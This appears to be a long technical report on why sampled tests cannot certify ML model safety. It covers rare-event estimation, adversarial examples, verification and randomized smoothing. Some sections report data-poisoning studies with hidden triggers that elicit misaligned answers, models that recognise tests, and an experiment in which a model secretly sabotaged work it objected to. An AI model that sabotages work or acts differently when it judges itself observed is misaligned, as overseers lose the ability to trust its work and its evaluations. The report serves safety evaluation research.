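Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare one. They used very small language models and eight distributions of random text. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. Two versions of importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to find inputs likelier to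 produce the rare token, gave the best estimates.

Both versions need to find at least one input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need such an input. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them into billions of artificial examples. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

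A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), reports that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because the search found no input that triggered them. This error is dangerous because a failed search gives the same result as a safe model. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to give estimates that are too high, because the two parts aren't independent.

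Parulekar and Liu's alternative is to break a rare event into steps. If one input in ten gets past the first threshold, one in ten of those gets past the second, and so on, nine steps reach one in a billion without the tester having to observe an event that rare directly. Their version works on internal activations and assumes that a fitted distribution describes them well. It was less biased than the recombination method, but when they penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method could score better because it tended to err toward overestimates.

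Wu and Hilton eventually want a test distribution that gives some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. Γ would then be finite, though probably enormous. If Γ were a million, guaranteeing a deployment failure rate below 0.1% would require a test failure rate below one in a billion, so this plan needs estimates of very small probabilities.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

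Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model gives a rare harmful answer to it. Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of the model whose internal activations they had altered so that it complied with harmful requests more often. They then reweighted its answers by how likely the original model was to give them. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples, which would contain only about one harmful answer at that rate, so the check is weak for the rarest cases. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to judge whether an answer is harmful.

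A proposal can fail even if it produces plenty of harmful answers. Suppose the original model has two equally likely ways of giving a harmful answer, and the proposal produces the first often and the second once in a million samples. Nearly every run of 1,000 samples will contain only the first, so its estimate will be half the true probability. Very occasionally, a run will include the second, whose enormous weight will make the estimate far too high. These rare overestimates bring the average over all possible runs to the correct value, even though almost every individual run is wrong.

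Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by training the proposal to make the rare event more common without moving too far from the original model. During training, they monitor how unevenly the weights are distributed and pull the proposal back when a few samples start to dominate. On events rarer than one in ten million, where they had reliable reference values, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. For GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. These estimates are imprecise, but they can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

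Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of a proposal distribution. They start many answers at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They copy answers in small groups and drop some from large ones, then divide each group's total weight among the answers now in it. The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it less precise. Testers can reuse the same samples if they later change the definition of harm.

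All three methods give a probability for one prompt. Rewording a request can change that probability a lot, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence about another.

### Extrapolating from the largest risks

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study how to use results from a few prompts to predict results across many. A prompt that draws a refusal may still have a small probability of drawing a harmful answer, and this probability varies between prompts. As people send more prompts, the highest probability among them rises, and the researchers found that it often follows a regular pattern.

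They turn each prompt's probability of a harmful answer, *p*, into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier prompts. They then rank the prompts and plot the logarithm of the share that score above each value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions this plot becomes nearly straight at the high end. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it:

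$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

Here *ψ<sub>n</sub>* is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* come from the fit. With 1,000 test prompts, we can extend the line to estimate the score of the riskiest prompt among 100,000.

They tested this with prompts that asked several Claude models about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

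Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. They correctly forecast whether any prompt's probability of producing the word would exceed 50% in three out of four cases.

Small risks also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The researchers also forecast this total risk from 1,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

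The forecast assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the plot. If one prompt in a million uses a trick that works every time, 1,000 ordinary prompts will probably give no sign of it. The researchers tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude, and a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six.

The forecast also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues didn't test it under any shift. Angell and colleagues later used similar forecasts on "unseen" prompts, but they made these by randomly dividing 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests into two sets. Almost every request would have had rewordings in both sets, so the result is weak evidence about new requests. Attackers also change their prompts once they learn what works. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real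 prompts during deployment, which would let the developer check whether the highest risks still follow the line.

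## Why no sample covers all possible inputs

Test results can put a statistical bound on how often a model fails on inputs from the distribution that the tester sampled. But no finite set of results can establish on its own that a model will never fail in a particular way, such as that a chatbot will never explain how to make a certain weapon, whatever the user types.

### Two models with the same results

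Suppose a model *f* has passed a test. Pick any input *z* that the test left out, and define a second model:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x\neq z\\ \text{a wrong answer} & \text{if } x=z\end{cases}$$

The two models give identical outputs throughout the test, so the results fit *g* exactly as well as they fit *f*. Even if *f* never fails, the test can't show that the tester has *f* and not *g*. Adding *z* to the test doesn't help for long, because the same argument applies to any other untested input. The argument stops working only when the tester has tried every input.

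This argument doesn't affect claims about failure rates. Since *g* differs from *f* on only one input, the two normally fail at almost the same rate, and the zero-failure bound holds for both.

No test can try every possible input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256<sup>150,528</sup> different images, which is more than 10<sup>362,000</sup>. Most of them look like static, but even the recognizable photographs are too numerous to test. People cannot see a change in the last binary digit of a colour value, and changing only those digits produces about 10<sup>45,313</sup> versions of a single photograph. For text, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

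### The objection that networks are regular

Nobody expects training to produce a model like *g*. Networks usually respond gradually to changes in their input, and one that recognizes a lorry will almost certainly still recognize it after one pixel changes. We therefore have good reason to think we can learn something about untested inputs from test results. But to reach a conclusion about *all* inputs, the tester has to prove how gradually the network responds.

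Even a proof that a classifier behaves consistently near its test images would leave most possible images uncovered. Suppose it were proved that whenever the classifier labels a test image correctly, it also labels correctly every image whose colour values all lie within 0.1 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each correctly classified test image would then cover a box of images spanning at most a fifth of the scale for each of the 150,528 colour values. Covering every possible image would take at least 5<sup>150,528</sup> boxes, or more than 10<sup>105,000</sup> test images.

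Trained networks are also less consistent across similar inputs than they seem. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an ImageNet classifier on photographs with strong random noise, without searching for pictures that would fool it. It classified about 57% of them correctly, but only about 10% of the published ImageNet-C versions, which have the same kind of noise plus light JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference. In one case, the network labelled the uncompressed picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed one "submarine" with 52%.

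### Failures that random inputs almost never trigger

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) describes a small network on which random testing does badly. Its input is a string of zeros and ones, and its output should always be 0. The network wrongly outputs 1 if one group of bits contains more than twice as many ones as a second group. The second group is twice as large as the first and normally contains about twice as many ones in a random string, so random strings rarely trigger the error.

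With 4,000 inputs in the first group and 8,000 in the second, the upper bound on the chance that a random string triggers the failure is below 10<sup>−217</sup>. But anyone who reads the network's weights can immediately construct a trigger by setting every input in the first group to one and every input in the second to zero.

Czumaj and Sohler also prove that an algorithm can reject networks like this one, with high probability, after reading a number of weights that doesn't grow with the size of the network. Their proof requires reading far too many weights to be practical here. They built the network by hand, so the result doesn't show how often training produces such failures. Cryptographic constructions can create failures that no efficient test of a model's outputs can find.

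### Failures close to every sample

Geometry gives another reason why failures can escape a random sample, and this one applies to any classifier. Take a photograph that the classifier gets right, and add Gaussian noise, a separate random amount for each colour value with standard deviation *σ*. Let *μ* be the share of noisy versions that the classifier gets wrong. Ford and colleagues use a theorem from 1975, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to show how far a typical noisy version is from the nearest error. If *μ* is between 0 and one half,

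$$\text{median distance}\;\le\;-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values.

The argument has two steps. First, suppose that the errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary at distance *d* from the photograph. Noise moves the image towards or away from this boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation *σ*, so the image crosses it with probability Φ(−*d*/*σ*). Setting this equal to *μ* gives *d* = −*σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*). Half the noisy images are closer to the boundary than the original and half are farther away, so *d* is also their median distance from an error.

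The second step deals with errors of any other shape, such as thin sheets or scattered specks. By the theorem, among all regions that contain a share *μ* of the noisy images, the flat-sided one has the fewest noisy images within any given distance of it. With any other shape, at least as many noisy images lie close to an error, so the median distance to an error is at most *d*.

For *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of one in a million, the bound is about 0.48, so at least half of the noisy images lie within that distance of an error. Their typical distance from the original photograph is *σ* times the square root of the number of colour values, or about 39 for a 224 by 224 image, which has 150,528 values. This distance is much larger because the noise is spread over 150,528 directions, while reaching an error may take movement in only one.

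| Error rate in noise | Random draws for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Median distance to the nearest error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.23 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 0.60 |
| One in 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.79 |

Between the first row and the third, errors become ten million times as hard to find by random sampling, but the bound on their distance from a sample changes by a factor of less than three. Almost every sampled input can therefore be close to an error even when random sampling almost never finds one.

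The theorem applies if the error rate *μ* is above zero. It doesn't prove that a given network has errors, and a test run with no errors can't show whether *μ* is zero. The theorem also measures distance from the noisy images, not from the original photograph. For the original, the formula is exact only if the decision boundary is flat, as it is for a linear classifier.

Ford and colleagues therefore tested real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error by following the network's gradients. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the distance predicted for a flat boundary.

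One example is a photograph of a panda. With noise of typical length 31, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions "miniature poodle", so a tester who drew 100 of them would have about a 90% chance of missing that error. A search found an image with the same label only 0.189 away from the photograph, and another search found one labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. These adversarial examples are direct evidence that failures can lie very close to an input even when random tests around it find none.

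### Training against noise and against attack

Developers can also use the link between noise and adversarial examples. If errors on noisy inputs and errors on adversarial examples come from the same boundary, moving that boundary farther from the inputs should reduce both. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial examples and one trained on noisy images. The table gives each network's accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

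| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training (*σ* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Frosted glass | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Both methods helped overall, and training on noise also made the networks somewhat harder to attack. But both methods made the networks much less accurate on foggy images, which an operator who looked only at the first row would miss. A network trained to resist small attacks also did worse than an ordinary one at reading handwritten digits with Gaussian noise, getting 78.2% right compared with 96.9%.

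Testing a defence on random noise is a simple way to check claims that it resists attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attackers' searches rely on. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this test would have given reason to doubt them. A defence that passes it could still be weak against a better search.

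Getting every ordinary image right doesn't guarantee safety from attack either. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) considers two equally common classes and an attacker who can move any input by a limited distance. If 40% of the inputs in each class can be paired with inputs in the other class that lie within that distance, the attacker can make any classifier fail on at least one input in each pair by presenting one in place of the other. The error rate under attack is then at least 20%, even if the classifier makes no mistakes when there is no attack. This matters less for tasks where such pairs are rare, such as telling cats from dogs, because a small change to a photograph of a cat rarely produces a photograph of a dog.

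### Failures close to the training data

A study of language models gives testers a good reason to look for failures close to the training data, as well as on the unfamiliar inputs they usually try. A model fine-tuned on insecure code or other narrow harmful data can start to misbehave broadly, and developers have several remedies for this, including mixing in harmless data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether these remedies remove the bad behaviour or only make it harder to find.

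In their first experiment, they generated 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 ordinary recipes without fish. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. Every question also had a version with a maritime theme.

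The models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions with any of the mixtures. But GPT-4o fine-tuned on the mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the question was about making money "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Fine-tuning did not change its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so a tester who used only TruthfulQA and the standard questions would have passed it.

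The effect was larger with code. The researchers mixed examples of insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the original eight questions with and without a coding prompt. This prompt told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, but didn't ask for anything harmful.

| Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions, mixtures up to 90% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
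|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

When the prompt resembled the training examples, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on a range of subjects besides code. With the coding prompt, some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. Results also varied by question in ways the average didn't show. On a question about what the model would wish for, misalignment sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose, so a tester can't assume that reducing the share of harmful data reduces harm on every prompt.

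A second remedy, training on harmless data afterwards, worked much better. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, although the remaining failures were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

The third remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested. Dubiński and colleagues added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to data that had given GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona, triggered by a particular answer format. When tested without a system prompt, models trained without the instruction gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with it almost never did, but they did so nearly every time when the instruction was included again. Some also did so after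 being told *never* to adopt unexpected characters, a trigger that few testers would think of.

These experiments used small amounts of deliberately harmful data and models that are no longer current, so the percentages don't carry over to today's systems. Some changes to the training also reduced misalignment. Under the exact training instruction, GPT-4.1's misalignment was 21.6% when it was trained on another model's wrong answers and 11.6% when it was trained on its own. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an Anthropic experiment with reinforcement learning, which they did not test themselves. In that experiment, safety training on chat prompts removed misalignment from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the model as an agent.

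A tester who has the training data can combine ordinary test questions with features of that data, such as its subject, layout or system prompt, but a tester without the data has to guess those features. If a prompt has 30 features that can each be present or absent, there are about a billion combinations, and a test that varies one feature at a time will miss any failure that requires two features together.

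### Learning under an unrestricted shift

A developer can try to avoid these problems by training the model to adapt to each new source, which researchers call domain adaptation. Unlabelled inputs from the new source are often easy to get, even if labels are expensive. However, researchers have proved limits on what any domain adaptation method can achieve.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled data from the old source and only unlabelled data from the new one. They considered three assumptions:

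1. The inputs from the two sources are similar.
2. Some classifier of the kind being trained does well on both sources.
3. The right answer for any given input is the same in both sources, so the shift is a covariate shift.

If either of the first two assumptions fails, the other two together are provably not enough to guarantee successful learning. This holds for every learning method that has no labels from the new source.

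An example with two hospitals shows why similarity is necessary. Suppose the new hospital's scanner produces images unlike any in the training data, and a grey patch on them may indicate either disease or health. In both cases, the developer has the same labelled images from the old hospital and the same unlabelled images from the new one. Any prediction for a new image is therefore right in one case and wrong in the other. A method's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. This is true even though, within each case, every image has one fixed label and a single classifier could do well at both hospitals.

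Similarity between the training inputs and the new inputs doesn't guarantee accuracy either. For example, the inputs could be positions on a line, with the training inputs at the even positions, all labeled 1, and the new inputs at the odd positions, all labeled 0. A simple classifier that cuts the line at one point can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs, so by that standard they are very similar. But a classifier that fits the training data gets every new input wrong. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates these results and notes that the learner's error can exceed one half with high probability.

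Ben David and colleagues also warn about reweighting, in which the developer gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. They describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly harms it in the other.

Even when stronger assumptions make learning possible, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the total number of examples needed can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people often read too much into this result, because the proof relies on problems that are hard even without a shift and so doesn't rule out efficient adaptation for problems that are easy without one.

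The hospital argument applies to testing as well as learning, so methods that predict accuracy from unlabelled images can't replace a labelled sample from the new hospital. Even that sample doesn't establish how accurate the model will be at the next hospital. Any guarantee that covers unsampled hospitals therefore has to include an assumption about how they may differ from the ones already tested.

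### Models that recognize a test

A language model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". If a model's behaviour changes in this way, adding more test prompts that it recognizes gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests rather than in ordinary use.

Suppose a model never misbehaves on prompts it classifies as tests and misbehaves on 2% of the rest. If it classifies 95% of test prompts and 20% of real prompts as tests, its failure rate is 0.1% in testing and 1.6% in use. A million more test prompts would only make the estimate of the 0.1% rate more precise.

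Current models can often distinguish tests from real use when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best.

These scores depend on how the researchers measured them. Which AI had written the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the models' ratings of real conversations. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best questions for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, assuming the models answer honestly.

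The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. This evidence is fairly direct, because the researchers changed the representations and kept the tests the same. Other results point to small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which compliance rates differed by more than one percentage point between conditions for only five of 25 models, and another in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did.

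Recognizing a test does not necessarily make a model behave better. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing the experiment's data with zeros. In 12 of the 20 runs, it wrote that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged seven of those 12 and four of the other eight, a difference far too small to show an effect in either direction. A model that believes nothing real is at stake might take more risks, in which case the test would overestimate the danger.

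A tester can search a model's written reasoning for statements that it is being tested, but finding none does little to show that the model hasn't recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a simple measurement of internal activations distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness. The internal measurement barely predicted which answers did show signs of it, with correlations below 0.19, and for most models it did no better than a random direction in the activations.

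The internal signal is also hard to interpret. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from chat logs, so the measurement may partly reflect differences in style or subject. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of awareness they measured.

Some developers now report these limits alongside their results. Anthropic writes that mentions of being evaluated are significantly more frequent in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use by how often the model mentions being tested, and finds similar rates except on tests of attempts to bypass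 the model's safety rules. This comparison can expose an unrealistic test, though the report acknowledges that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Testers can make their prompts more realistic by starting from real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write it. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, which AI had written the original conversation still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. The researchers recommend using conversations with models from the new model's family, which a developer can do only if it has already released a model in that family.

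## Methods that support stronger claims

To claim more than a failure rate on sampled inputs, a tester needs something in addition to the sample, such as a calculation from the model's weights or an enforced limit on where people use the model. There are six main ways to support a stronger claim.

| Method | What success establishes | Over which inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | That a failure exists | The input found | Skilled people or computing time |
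| Formal verification | That a network never breaks a stated rule | A region defined in mathematics, often tiny changes to one image | Computing time, which can grow very quickly with the network |
| Randomized smoothing | That the answer of an averaged classifier stays the same, with stated confidence | All changes up to a certain size to one image | About 100,000 runs per image, and some accuracy |
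| Distributional certificate | A limit on the average failure rate | Every distribution within a stated distance of the tested one | Evidence that deployment stays within that distance |
| Proof plus sampling | A limit on the failure rate | One known distribution | A solver and an exact description of the distribution |
| Restricted use and run-time checks | That the system stops or hands over control when a check fails | Whatever the check can recognize | False alarms and a safe fallback |

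### Searching for failures

In an adversarial search, a person or program looks for an input that makes the model fail. One confirmed failure proves that the model isn't robust across the whole set of inputs being searched, but finding no failures proves little, because a better method or a longer search might have found one.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how much faster a search can find failures than random testing. Some agents drove a simulated car and failed if they hit a wall, while others kept a simulated human body standing and failed if it fell. The finished agents failed too rarely for a second network to learn which starting conditions lead to failure, so the researchers trained it on records from earlier in the agents' training, when they failed more often. The researchers then drew many starting conditions, ran the finished agent on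 the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| Agent | Attempts to find a failure, random testing | Attempts, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These are medians over five agents of each kind. Training a humanoid agent took about 300,000 attempts, and a random test with that many attempts would have had less than a 95% chance of finding one failure. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the test couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen using guided testing was over three times as robust as the one chosen using random testing.

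The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of earlier versions. If training removed the old faults and left a different kind, the predictor would direct the search to the wrong places. The researchers also tried rerunning every starting condition that had caused a failure in training. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those but still fell when started from others.

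A weak search can do harm if people treat its result as evidence of safety. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that many models seemed robust under weak attacks, but their accuracy fell to essentially 0% under stronger ones.

Developers can also train a model on the failures that a search finds. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to reject any of a language model's story continuations in which a character was injured. Contractors first wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier accepted, and GPT-3 then paraphrased them. In a third round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers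 added the new examples to the training data and trained a new classifier.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious passages missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The random test couldn't detect the improvement. Two misses in 2,447 give a 95% upper bound of about 0.26% on the miss rate, yet a contractor with the tool could still defeat the final classifier in under half an hour. Even that time depends on who is searching, since the researchers tried different strategies from the contractors and found more blatant failures. Achieving the low miss rate also meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless passages, which did little harm in this task because the language model could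 write another continuation.

Developers now often use an AI model as the attacker, as in Petri, the reserve test in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study. Automated searches take less effort, but a search that finds no failures still doesn't prove that none exist. To check whether tools make this distinction, the 2026 verification competition included SoundnessBench, a set of problems whose makers planted failures that standard searches have trouble finding (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool that treats an empty search as a proof will get these problems wrong. One competitor, SobolBox, sometimes declares a rule satisfied based on a search, and its developer calls those answers "high-confidence but unsound".

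### Carrying bounds through a network

Formal verification can prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a region without running the network on each one. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest values each input can take. From these it calculates bounds on the value of each neuron, layer by layer, through to the output.

Suppose a network has one input, the brightness *x*, and two neurons. The first neuron outputs max(0, 2*x*) and the second outputs max(0, *x*). The score is the first output minus the second, and the network classifies the input as "lorry" if the score is above zero. The method estimates the lowest possible score by subtracting the second neuron's highest value from the first neuron's lowest.

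| Brightness | First neuron | Second neuron | Calculated bounds on the score | Actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The bounds in the first row prove that the network answers "lorry" for every brightness from 0.4 to 0.6. The proof fails in the second row, although the actual score is always positive. The lower bound of −0.1 combines the first neuron's output at a brightness of 0.3 with the second neuron's output at 0.7, and these can't occur together. Kohli and colleagues describe a more refined bounding method as "sound but incomplete", and this one is too, because it never proves a false claim but fails to prove some true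 ones.

Splitting the range in half, as in the last two rows, completes the proof. Leading verification tools also split problems into parts, and they calculate tighter bounds by tracking how neurons depend on the inputs. For a large network, the number of parts can grow so quickly that the tool runs out of time.

In the 2026 competition, 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 problems, and in some of those only one pixel could change. One set of problems used two vision transformers, image classifiers that are closer in design to current AI models. They had at most 76,000 parameters and correctly classified only about 60% of ordinary test images. Large language models have billions of parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin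 and colleagues, 2026) describes severe problems of scale and specification in verifying such models directly.

Networks are easier to verify if developers train them for it. One of the competition's problem sets used six image classifiers trained this way. The set's proposer had first run a leading verifier on 10,000 images per network, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, "proved" means that the network classifies the image correctly and that the verifier proved no change within the allowed size would alter its answer.

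| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The results don't show which network is more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on some images and left them undecided. In the first two rows, the standard network has the higher proved accuracy, but if every undecided image turned out to be safe, the wide network would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%.

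The regions are also small. In one set of problems, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A proof can cover a larger or more natural shift if somebody can describe the shift mathematically. In another set, for example, a digit classifier is connected to a network that generates slanted versions of a digit, and the task is to determine whether the classifier is right on every version within a range of the generator's settings. Such a proof covers only the images the generator can make, so it has the same weakness as a test with synthetic fog.

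Verification can cover much more for small control systems. In one set of problems, two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds, describe each system, and the proof must cover every possible state.

Even a correct proof applies to the network as a mathematical function, and the network may behave differently when it runs on a computer. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and rounding can change the network's output for an input very close to a decision boundary. Verifiers can also have bugs. The competition gives a verifier 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

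### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks because it never examines their weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier *f* and define a new one, *g*:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr[\,f(x+\varepsilon)=c\,],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

To classify an image *x*, *g* considers how *f* would label copies of *x* with random noise of standard deviation *σ*, and gives the most likely label. Let *p<sub>A</sub>* be the probability of that label and *p<sub>B</sub>* the probability of the next most likely one. The researchers prove that *g* gives the same answer for every image within a distance *R* of *x*, where

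$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is again the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates them:

1. Run *f* on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run *f* on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it gives that label.
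3. Calculate a lower bound on *p<sub>A</sub>* that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, use 1 − *p<sub>A</sub>* as the upper bound on *p<sub>B</sub>*. The radius is then *σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*). Otherwise, decline to certify the image.

For example, if *σ* is 0.5 and *f* classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 copies as "lorry", the lower bound on *p<sub>A</sub>* is about 98.9%, which gives a radius of about 1.1.

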